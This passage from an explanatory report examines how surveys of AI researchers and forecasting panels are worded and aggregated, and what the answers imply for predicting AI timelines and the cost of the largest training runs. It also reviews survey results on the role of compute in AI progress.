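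Bouchard had also complained about the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option, and the list may have changed their idea of what counts as slow. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy and colleagues had described the slow scenario in their summary as a plateau close to current levels, so readers of the summary could picture much less progress than the panellists who had read the full description.

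### Percentages and "1 in X"

Bouchard cited an earlier result from the same institute to show how much wording can matter. In a public survey connected with its 2022 tournament, college graduates gave a median 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The organisers later asked them to give the same chance as "1 in X", after showing them examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues note that for extinction caused by AI, the answers from the two methods differed by nearly six orders of magnitude.

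The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which mattered more. The respondents were also members of the public. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may protect them to some extent, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment does show that people can be badly inconsistent about very small probabilities, which some spending forecasts involve. A panellist who gives a "1%" chance of a trillion-dollar training run by 2030 might write "1 in 10,000" on a different form.

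### What a question about training spending must fix

The experiments on wording concern dates and probabilities rather than dollars. A question about training spending has the same weaknesses and some of its own, because "the cost of the most expensive training run" can mean many things. Before anyone answers, the organisers have to settle at least these points:

- Does the cost cover only the final training run, or also the experiments and failed attempts that came before it?
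- Does a run count only if its developer has announced the model, or also if the developer keeps it secret?
- Is the cost the amortised cost, the rental cost or the acquisition cost of the hardware?
- In which year's dollars should panellists answer, and by what date must the run have finished?
- Who will judge the outcome, and from what evidence?

Organisers can settle several of these points at once by naming a published data series. LEAP did this by defining private AI investment as the figure Our World in Data reports. But panellists then have to forecast the series with its gaps, which Murphy and colleagues note include gaps in its coverage of data centres and chip manufacturing. A panellist could correctly predict a boom in data-centre construction that barely shows up in the series.

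The background figures that organisers show also matter. In another LEAP question, panellists saw that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A newer version of the source paper put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast is nine times the figure panellists saw but only about four times the revised midpoint. Anyone who forecast a multiple of the starting figure would have answered differently if shown the newer one. Published training costs could skew forecasts in the same way, because they are mostly outside estimates.

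Organisers also have to choose how panellists answer. Panellists can name the dollar amounts that match their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, or they can give the probability that the cost exceeds $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. The first format corresponds to the fixed-probabilities framing and the second to the fixed-years framing, and the listed amounts could act as hints, just as the listed years may. With enough panellists, organisers could give each version to a random half and publish both results.

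A constructed example shows how much the definitions alone can change. Suppose that the most expensive announced model of 2030 has a final training run with an amortised cost of $2 billion, according to the developer's accounts. Suppose also that:

- renting the hardware would have cost twice as much, and buying it cost 20 times as much, the ratios that Cottier and colleagues found on average and for GPT-4 respectively;
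- all the compute for the model's development, including the final run, cost three times as much as that run;
- another company has secretly completed a run that cost half as much again;
- prices have risen 3% a year since 2025.

A panellist who foresees all of this perfectly would still have to give a different answer to each version of the question:

| Version of the question | Correct answer |
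|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run, announced models only, 2030 dollars, from the developer's accounts | $2.0 billion |
| The same in 2025 dollars | $1.7 billion |
| The same, but secret runs count | $3.0 billion |
| The same, but at rental prices | $4.0 billion |
| The same, but with experiments and failed attempts | $6.0 billion |
| The same, but for the purchase of the hardware | $40 billion |
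| The same, but an outside analyst judges | $1.4–3.3 billion |

In the last row, the analyst knows how many FLOP the run took but has to guess the chips' utilisation. The true utilisation is 25%, and the two ends of the range come from guesses of 35% and 15%.

The effects of these choices also multiply. An analyst who guesses 35% and converts to 2025 dollars gets $1.2 billion. If secret runs count and the question is about the cost of buying the hardware, the correct answer is $60 billion, about 50 times as much.

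If the organisers write only "cost", even the panel's median can be meaningless. Suppose ten panellists foresee this future perfectly, but five give the amortised cost of $2 billion and five give the purchase price of $40 billion. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is $21 billion, which is not the correct answer to any version of the question in the table.

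## How individual forecasts are combined

Even when everyone understands a question the same way, organisers have to turn many answers into one forecast. The ESPAI team fits a curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves. Adamczewski tried other types of curve and average on the 2023 data. Changing the type of average affected the combined forecast a lot, mostly at the early and late ends, while changing the type of curve hardly affected it.

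### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues first clean the data. In 2023, they found that 196 participants had given probabilities that fell over time, and removed those answers because the chance that a milestone has been reached can't fall as time passes. They changed "2033" to 10 where the form asked for a number of years, and entered "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years.

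Each usable answer consists of three points, each pairing a year with a probability. A respondent who gave the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing would put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fits a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times, to these points. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today, rises, and levels off at 1. Two parameters determine the curve. The scale stretches it along the time axis, and the shape controls how slowly it starts to rise.

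Software looks for the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three points. If the respondent's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the curve's probabilities for the same years are q₁, q₂ and q₃, it minimises:

*squared error = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²*

A curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits the above respondent's answers well. It gives 10%, 50% and 88% where the respondent gave 10%, 50% and 90%.

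The team then averages everyone's probabilities for each year to produce a combined curve. If three people's curves give HLMI a 2%, 30% and 69% chance by 2040, the combined curve gives it about 34%. HLMI's published date of 2047 is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used this method in the 2016 survey, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* adopted the same way of fitting curves.

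The team needs fitted curves to combine the two framings, because one group gives probabilities and the other gives years. The curves also make surveys easier to compare. "Within 10 years" meant 2026 in the first survey and 2033 in the third, so an analyst needs a curve to find what the earlier respondents thought about 2033.

### Curves that miss their points

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. For example, a gamma curve that gives 10% at 10 years and 50% at 20 years reaches 90% at about 35 years. A respondent who expects either a breakthrough soon or a very long wait might give the same first two points but put the 90% point at 100 years, and no gamma curve passes through all three.

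Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. The worst curves passed through two of the three points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it more than 99.98%, which raised the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

Squared error allows this because it measures only the gap between two probabilities. A curve can't go above 100%, so it can overshoot a 90% point by at most ten percentage points. That overshoot gets the same penalty as giving 60% where the respondent gave 50%, although overshooting to 100% treats a fairly confident respondent as completely sure.

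Adamczewski recommends log loss instead. For each point it is:

*log loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]*

Log loss is lowest when the curve matches the respondent's probability, and it grows without limit as the curve approaches 0% or 100% when the respondent is unsure. In the 150-year example, the excess over the minimum loss is about 27 times the excess from giving 60% instead of 50%. With log loss, the outer points no longer had a negligible effect on the fitted curves.

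He also tried "flexible" curves, which always pass through all three points. The mathematics behind them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so others can check the results. He prefers them because nobody had explained why researchers' beliefs should follow a gamma distribution.

Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski writes that he does not fully understand why, though he notes that most of the original fits were acceptable. The limit on the size of each error is probably another reason. If 15% of the curves overshot by the full ten points in the same year, that year's average would be only 1.5 points too high.

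Zhang and colleagues point out that the gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, even if the respondent thinks HLMI may never arrive. This fault matters for distant dates.

### Three ways to average probabilities

The mean of probabilities, which ESPAI uses, is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. The median is the middle forecast. To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts, and converts the result back to a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting that average back to a probability gives the same result.

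Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the first pair, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their product is 1/891, and its square root is about 1/30, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. In the second pair, the lower forecast is a tenth as large, which hardly changes the mean but reduces the geometric mean by two-thirds. With only two forecasts, the median equals the mean. If a third person forecasts 20%, the median is 10% in both cases.

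Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this sensitivity as a reason to use the geometric mean, which takes account of how low experts' probabilities are. An expert should need strong evidence to go from 1% to 0.1%, and the mean of probabilities discards nearly all of that evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the method as averaging the experts' evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, so on a logarithmic scale evidence adds up and can be averaged.

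*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same 1% and 10% to argue for the ordinary mean. In its example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears these figures from two experts and can't tell which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right formula depends on how the forecasts were formed. The mean is correct if exactly one forecast applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is correct if two forecasters start from the same view and then see independent evidence. If they start from even odds, forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 0.11%, which is lower than either because each forecaster has separate reasons for doubt. The geometric mean is correct if the evidence is independent but both forecasters treat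 it as twice as strong as it is, measured in log-odds.

Machine-learning researchers fit none of these cases exactly. They read many of the same papers, so multiplying the odds of 1,714 people would count the same evidence many times and produce a near-certainty. Some of their disagreement probably comes from rival theories of AI progress, only one of which can be right, which is a reason to use the mean. But some of it is noise from people who have never thought about the date before, so there is also a case for a method that limits the influence of outlying answers.

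The plain geometric mean doesn't work for ESPAI because many respondents give forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. A single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%, a single forecast of 100% makes it 100%, and if both occur the result is undefined. An analyst can raise forecasts below a chosen floor to that floor and lower those above a matching ceiling to that ceiling, but the result then depends largely on the limits chosen. Adamczewski found that with limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean came close to ESPAI's ordinary mean. He considers those limits extreme, since half of the respondents had to answer at exactly 10% and 90%.

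Averaging years instead of probabilities works even worse. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000, while the median was 70. Three "never" answers among 380 people, entered as 100 million years each, would produce a mean of about that size. Such answers don't distort ESPAI's published forecast, because it averages probabilities, and a person who answers "never" counts as close to 0%.

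Taking the median avoids the choice between averaging years and averaging probabilities because it gives the same result for both. For example, if half of the respondents' curves have reached 50% by 2073, then 2073 is the median year for a 50% chance, and 50% is the median probability for 2073.

### How the mean and the median differ

In surveys about AI, the mean probability is usually above the median for near dates and below it for distant ones. Among respondents who gave a probability of HLMI within 10 years, the median was 10% but the mean was 18.3%, because at least 15% of them gave 50% or more. For distant dates, a minority who still give low probabilities pull the mean down.

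*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows the same pattern for another question, when AI systems with subjective experience will exist. For AI researchers, the two averages of the fitted curves were:

| By the year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| 2040 | 40.5% | 33.0% |
| 2050 | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 2060 | 56.8% | 58.7% |

For 2030, the mean gives a probability more than twice as high as the median does. Quoting only the date for a 50% chance would hide this difference and make the methods look interchangeable.

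The median curve is steeper, which implies more confidence about the date. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well forecasters judge their own uncertainty. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) review research on this in other fields in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*. If every forecaster's probabilities are reliable, averaging them makes the combined forecast too spread out, unless all the forecasts are identical. If the forecasters are overconfident and disagree somewhat, the extra spread can correct for this overconfidence. Nobody can yet check which is true of AI researchers' HLMI forecasts, so there is no strong reason to replace ESPAI's mean.

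For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues took the median of all respondents' shape numbers and, separately, the median of their scale numbers, and drew one gamma curve from the two. They had planned to use the mean of probabilities but switched because they had seen evidence that the new method was more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. It gave a steeper curve with nearly the same date for a 50% chance. Applied to the 2016 data, it put HLMI in 2058, three years earlier than the mean of probabilities did. Because the median shape and the median scale can come from different people, the curve may not resemble any respondent's forecast.

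### The 2023 forecast recalculated

Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, giving the two questions equal weight and using flexible curves and the median. The table compares it with the separate curves that the published method produces:

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, with the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
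| HLMI, with the mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, with the mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's table, and its 50% date is six years earlier than the 2116 in the published paper.

The 50% date of 2073 is later than HLMI's 2047 mainly because the combined forecast includes the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski applied his method to each question separately, he got 50% dates very similar to the published ones. The type of average matters more for the 80% dates. A mean can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of the respondents' curves stay near zero, and for FAOL that lasts for centuries. The median reaches 80% once half of the curves do.

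Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL questions because he expects readers to remember only one number, and separate results would let them pick the one they prefer. He has moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement. The combined date of 2073 is a reasonable compromise if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but if they are different events, it is not a forecast of either. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, although using the median changes the numbers more than using the flexible curves does.

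He is most confident about showing how widely respondents disagree. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of the curves gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the wording, because the combined data include both framings and both questions. But for FAOL alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 still formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so averaging them can produce a probability that few respondents hold.

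The respondents seem unaware of how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, and 44% answered "not much", while only 10% answered "a lot". In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace accepts that forecasts this far apart must be fairly inaccurate on average, but adds that the combined forecast could still be good.

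The shaded band around the average curve in the published graphs is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it is so narrow that readers could easily miss how much respondents disagree. A band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole graph. To calculate the confidence interval, analysts draw thousands of random samples from the respondents and see how much the average changes from one sample to the next. The interval narrows as more people answer, so the larger sample in 2023 would have cut its width by almost half even if opinions had stayed equally far apart. Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that the thinner band does not mean that respondents' predictions had converged.

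### Averaging dollar amounts

Probabilities can't go above 100%, but forecasts of a training run's cost have no upper limit, so the choice of average can matter much more. Suppose that three people forecast the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030, and their answers are $100 million, $1 billion and $100 billion:

| Type of average | Result | Result if the highest forecast doubles |
|---|---|---|
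| Arithmetic mean | $34 billion | $67 billion |
| Median | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Geometric mean | $2.2 billion | $2.7 billion |

The arithmetic mean is defensible if each of the three forecasts is equally likely to be right and the reader needs the expected amount. A chip supplier whose sales rise in proportion to spending might want this figure. The mean is a poor guess at the actual cost because it lies far from all three forecasts and depends almost entirely on the highest one. If the third person misread the question and gave the price of the whole cluster, that mistake accounts for nearly all of the $34 billion.

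The median is the safest choice when some panellists may have misread the question or typed too many zeros. It also stays the same whether the analyst works in dollars or in logarithms. But it uses only the middle of the panel. In a panel of three, if the middle answer were $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the median would be five times as high. The median is much more stable in a large panel, unless the answers form two clusters with a gap between them.

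The geometric mean is the cube root of the three forecasts multiplied together. It suits forecasts that tend to be wrong by a factor, such as ten times too high or ten times too low, as forecasts based on growth rates do. Suppose all three panellists started from GPT-4's estimated $40 million in 2023 and assumed steady growth for seven years. Their forecasts would imply that costs grow 1.14-fold, 1.58-fold and 3.06-fold a year. The geometric mean of those rates is 1.77, and seven years of growth at that rate leads to $2.2 billion, the geometric mean of the three costs. Taking the geometric mean of the forecasts is therefore the same as averaging the panellists' growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

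The geometric mean of a set of forecasts estimates the median of a log-normal distribution. The LessWrong post *aggregating forecasts* defends using it on the mistaken ground that it estimates the expected value. The two differ enormously when forecasts are far apart. A log-normal curve fitted to the three forecasts by the standard method has a median of $2.2 billion and an expected value of about $130 billion, higher than any of the forecasts. Three forecasts are far too few to make the $130 billion figure reliable, but the geometric mean is still unsuitable for estimating the expected cost.

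The median and the geometric mean are both reasonable ways to combine forecasts of what the largest training run will probably cost. When they differ a lot, the panel's forecasts are skewed even on a logarithmic scale, and readers should see the individual forecasts.

### What a panel's median percentiles mean

Panellists often give several percentiles each, and the organisers publish the group's median for each percentile, as the XPT did for training costs. The resulting 5th and 95th percentiles describe how unsure a typical panellist is rather than the range of opinion on the panel, so they can be close together even when panellists disagree completely.

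Consider five panellists who are all confident that they know the cost to within a factor of two:

| Panellist | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| B | $100 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| C | $500 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| D | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| E | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
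| **Median of the column** | **$500 million** | **$1 billion** | **$2 billion** |

The panel's published range would be $500 million to $2 billion. Only C is 90% sure that the cost will fall in that range, but a reader might conclude that the whole panel is. The other four put their medians outside the range, and the highest of the five medians is a thousand times the lowest.

Averaging the panellists' probabilities gives a very different forecast. If each panellist's uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, the average probability that the cost falls between $500 million and $2 billion is about 18%. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the averaged curve are roughly $75 million and $130 billion.

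The published range can also be very wide when the panellists agree, as it would be if all five gave $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion. In either case, a reader who sees only the median percentiles can't tell how much the panellists disagree.

Howerton and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. When an analyst averages probabilities with equal weights:

*variance of the combined forecast = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means*

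When forecasts are combined by averaging their probabilities, the variance (a measure of spread) of the result includes both the forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. In one example, two models predict the number of cases of a disease. The first expects 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10, and the second expects 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two humps and a standard deviation of about 12.7. Averaging the percentiles gives a single hump at 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5, which is less than the first model's own uncertainty. Taking the median of the percentiles, as panels do, also leaves out this disagreement.

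Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between the two by asking why the forecasts differ. Averaging makes sense if each is a noisy version of the same correct forecast, because the differences are then errors. If the forecasts describe different possible futures, the differences are part of the uncertainty and the analyst should keep them. Forecasts of training costs seem closer to the second case. Someone who expects investors to lose patience and someone who expects governments to pay for ever larger runs are describing different futures, and the figure halfway between their forecasts may be the least likely outcome.

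Adamczewski's combined dates have the same limitation because he also takes a median across people's curves. The 55-year gap between his 20% and 80% dates leaves out much of the disagreement, which his graph shows separately by shading the middle half of the individual curves. A spending panel could similarly publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of its members' medians next to the median percentiles. In the example above, these would be $200 million and $10 billion, so readers could see that the panel is split.

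### Weighting forecasters by track record

Analysts can weight any of these averages to give some people more influence than others. In a weighted mean, the analyst multiplies each forecast by a weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to 1. ESPAI gives every respondent to a question the same weight. Analysts can instead base the weights on how accurate each person's earlier forecasts were.

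The argument for unequal weights is that some people forecast better than others, and equal weights let uninformed people dilute their judgement. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that an equally weighted average is also vulnerable to malicious forecasters, and cites work by Winkler and Clemen in which averaging only the high performers' forecasts reduced the error significantly.

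The main difficulty in weighting forecasters by past accuracy is getting a record that reliably reflects skill. Suppose one forecaster answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly in the long run and another answers 60% correctly. After ten independent questions, the weaker forecaster has a 24% chance of having the higher score and a 17% chance of a tie. Questions about AI are also often related, so a person who was right about one surprise can appear to have been right about a dozen separate things. Howerton and colleagues report that equal weights work surprisingly well in many fields, perhaps for such reasons.

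Weighting forecasts by past accuracy is mostly impossible for ESPAI because respondents have no common record of scored forecasts. Even with such a record, skill at predicting next year's benchmark results might not carry over to a question as distant as HLMI. Accuracy weighting is more promising for spending, because a standing panel can forecast next year's largest training cost and compare its answers with an estimate soon afterwards. The weights would still partly reflect skill at guessing how outside analysts estimate undisclosed costs.

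An organiser who lacks the forecasters' track records can trim the forecasts instead, leaving out the most extreme ones and weighting the rest equally. This narrows the combined forecast, which helps if it would otherwise be too wide but hurts if the outliers were right. Howerton and colleagues describe the median as the most extreme form of trimming, since it discards everything but the middle.

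Weights also don't remove the need to choose a type of average. Suppose past accuracy justifies weights of 40% for the $100 million forecast in the earlier example, 50% for the $1 billion forecast and 10% for the $100 billion forecast. The weighted median is still $1 billion, and the weighted geometric mean is about $630 million. The weighted arithmetic mean is $10.5 billion, more than ten times either of the two forecasts with the most weight.

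## What researchers say about the role of compute in progress

Panellists who forecast the cost of future training runs need a view on whether more compute will keep producing better models. Several surveys have asked machine-learning researchers about the role of compute in progress.

### Progress with half the inputs

ESPAI includes questions about how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been over the past decade if AI research had had less of some input. Respondents could interpret "progress" as they liked. In 2016, AI Impacts gave each person who reached this part of the survey three of five such questions, chosen at random.

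| Input | Imagined change over the past decade | Answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% |
| Hardware | Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 64 | 50% |
| Training data | Half as much effort put into larger and more available datasets | 71 | 40% |
| Funding | Half as much money for academic and industry labs | 68 | 40% |
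| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |

The 333 answers came from only about 110 people. Hardware and algorithms tied for first, but the five hypothetical changes differed in size. AI Impacts roughly halved the fall in hardware costs on a logarithmic scale, which would have left computing four times as expensive at the end of the decade as it really was, while the funding question only halved each lab's budget.

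The example answers printed with the questions may also have influenced responses. All five questions gave 20% as an example, but the hardware question also gave 75% and the researcher question also gave 50%.

The five median losses add up to 210%, so they are not shares of past progress. If each input had contributed a separate share, halving all five would have halved progress, and the losses would add up to 50%. Some overlap between the inputs makes sense, because funding pays for researchers and hardware, and researchers invent algorithms.

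In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues again found the largest estimated loss of progress for hardware, but algorithms fell from joint first to joint last, with researcher effort. The earlier ranking was uncertain because only 59 people answered about algorithms in 2016. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the questions, because far more respondents than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% means that AI would have made no progress with half of one input, which few researchers can believe.

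Grace and colleagues note that the estimates for the five inputs were fairly similar, which counts against the common view that cheaper computing is the dominant driver of progress. But most of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets rather than cheaper computing, so a researcher could believe that compute drove nearly all of the gains and still expect slower price declines to reduce progress only modestly. The funding question doesn't isolate the effect of larger compute budgets, because it combines money for chips with money for salaries and everything else.

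The answers also fit poorly with how forecasters usually think about compute. At the 4.4-fold yearly growth since 2010, training compute doubles about 21 times in a decade. If progress is proportional to the number of doublings, halving every training budget for the whole decade would remove one doubling, or about 5% of the progress. The median respondent in 2016 expected halving the funding to reduce progress by 40%. Respondents may have been thinking of lost researchers and closed laboratories, or they may have assumed that progress is roughly proportional to money. Forecasters can't tell from these answers what a training run ten times larger would achieve.

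### What holds back researchers' own projects

In June and July 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked American AI researchers about compute in much more detail. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues presented them again in a 2024 conference paper, *Resource Democratization*.

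The team collected email addresses for 27,172 authors with American affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Because academics dominated that list, the team added 3,894 people from LinkedIn who worked as AI engineers or in technical jobs at AI start-ups. The team received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If it wrote to everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% answered, a much lower rate than ESPAI's. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

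Respondents consistently ranked skilled people above compute. When asked about the project they thought had contributed most to their field in the previous five years, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Gelles and colleagues also asked what respondents would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled. Hiring researchers or engineers was the choice of 52%, while about a fifth chose compute and a similar share chose data.

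Researchers also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because they had too little compute. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason.

One of the most widely repeated results concerns the drivers of progress in AI as a whole. Respondents rated five factors separately, first for the past decade and then for the next one. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress or would do so:

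| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents could strongly agree about all five drivers of progress and did not have to choose a main one. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin therefore misread the survey when it reported that 59% thought compute had primarily driven past progress and only 40% thought it would be the main driver in future. The 40% also leaves out anyone who agreed less strongly. Compute fell from first place for past progress to fourth for future progress, but it was only four points behind data, in second place. Gelles and colleagues found only two statistically significant changes, the drop for compute and the rise for algorithms.

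CSET's report warns that the predicted shift towards algorithms may reflect "the researchers' own interests rather than a developing trend", in a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote. Researchers tend to find progress from more compute less interesting than progress that needs their own ideas, even though more compute often works better. The prediction may still be right, but this possible bias is a good reason not to base a spending forecast on it.

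Company leaders have the opposite incentive. As Fortune (2025) noted, predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that general intelligence is near help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on hardware and energy.

### Typical projects and the largest training runs

The CSET survey mostly describes projects far smaller than a leading company's training run. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents how many GPU-hours their most compute-intensive project had used. Few people were at the top of the scale, so the team grouped everyone above 50,000 GPU-hours together. At $2 an hour, 50,000 hours cost $100,000. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, at the utilisation assumed earlier, needs 11.2 million chip-hours, more than 200 times as many.

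Survey respondents who used more compute worried more about not having enough of it and were more likely to say that compute had driven progress and would continue to do so. Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours, so Gelles and colleagues learned more about respondents' concerns from their compute use than from where they worked. The heaviest users are the respondents closest to the people who plan the largest training runs, and an average across all respondents obscures these users' views.

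In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said they think academics with little compute have already settled into subfields and projects that don't need much. These academics can truthfully report that a lack of compute rarely stops their projects, because they no longer consider the projects it would stop. Asking researchers which projects they would start if compute were free might therefore produce a very different answer. The CSET survey provides slight evidence for this, since more respondents wanted the government to provide compute (268) than data (238), although lack of data had disrupted their projects more often.

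Musser, lead author of CSET's report, later urged policymakers to respond to the AI field as a whole rather than to "a few important but anomalous language models". This is sensible advice for a government deciding how to support thousands of research groups, but a forecast of the most expensive training run is about those anomalous models.

The survey also closed four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers' priorities may have changed since. Compute has a larger role in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which reports on interviews about AI systems that could do AI research themselves. Compute came up in 11 of the 16 interviews that touched on what might limit such systems, and data came up in five. Some interviewees regarded the limits on compute as an engineering problem that more scaling could solve, while others thought physical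 limits might prevent explosive growth. The interviews involved so few people and such a different question that they don't show that opinion has changed since 2022.

### How the answers compare with measurements

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from the record of past models that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from increases in scale, and the rest from better methods and other factors.

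Epoch AI's estimate and the CSET survey both put compute first for the past decade, although the 59% is a share of respondents and the two-thirds is a share of progress. The estimate also covers only language models, while many respondents worked in robotics, computer vision or other areas where scale may have mattered less.

Training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. If the same split held for the whole decade, Epoch AI's estimate would imply that higher spending accounts for roughly half of the improvement in language models and cheaper hardware for roughly a sixth. This makes the ESPAI result less surprising, because cheaper hardware alone was probably never the dominant driver of progress, even if compute was.

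These shares describe the past and don't show what the next increase in spending will achieve. Scale and methods are also hard to separate, because some new methods may be useful only in large training runs. The CSET respondents could be right that algorithms will matter more in the next decade, even if their answers partly reflected a preference for their own kind of work.

A larger role for algorithms would not necessarily reduce spending either. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a company can get that result for half the money. But the company can also get a better model with its existing budget, which can make an even larger budget worthwhile. Which effect is stronger depends on how much customers will pay for the better model, and no CSET question covered that.

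### Doubts about scale and decisions to spend

Another survey, published in March 2025, seems more directly relevant to spending. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed AI researchers for a report on the future of the field. According to Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

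Respondents could choose which of the report's topics to answer questions about, though news coverage usually attributes the 76% figure to all 475 of them. AAAI reports that slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI systems with physical bodies. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% would be a share of roughly 150 to 260 people. Those people would also have been interested enough in AGI to choose the topic. Of all 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research.

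Their doubts about scaling probably reflect a belief that AI needs other methods. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the methods in a system with human-level reasoning. CSET's warning about researchers' own interests could apply here too, since 79% of this group said reasoning was relevant to their research.

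The headline of Landymore's article presents an opinion about AGI as an opinion about investment, which assumes that companies spend money on training only because they expect scale to produce AGI. But a company can profit from a model that writes better software or answers customers' questions more reliably, even if that model is far from AGI. It may also pay for a larger training run to avoid losing customers to a competitor that does.

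The chance of AGI could justify a large training run even if success is very unlikely. If a company's directors see a 5% chance that a $10 billion run will lead to AGI, which they value at $1 trillion, the expected value is $50 billion, five times the cost. The directors could therefore answer "very unlikely" in AAAI's survey and still approve the run.

Doubt about scaling and high spending coexisted at Meta. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up" large language models would not lead to human-level AI, Fortune reported. Meta was one of the four companies whose combined capital spending is set to nearly triple between 2024 and 2026. This doesn't prove LeCun or the AAAI respondents wrong, because their claim was about AGI, not budgets. But a forecaster who treated their scepticism as a prediction that spending would soon level off would have been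 badly wrong.

Conversely, a researcher who is certain that scale is enough for AGI may still expect spending to stall because companies run short of money, chips or electricity.

Researchers' doubts could still affect spending if investors or directors shared them. They would matter most for training runs that expected sales can't justify, where the company is relying partly on the hope of AGI. To measure this, survey organisers would have to ask separately whether a run ten times larger would produce a much better model, whether that model would earn back its cost, and whether anyone would fund the run regardless. AAAI's question about AGI doesn't cover any of these.

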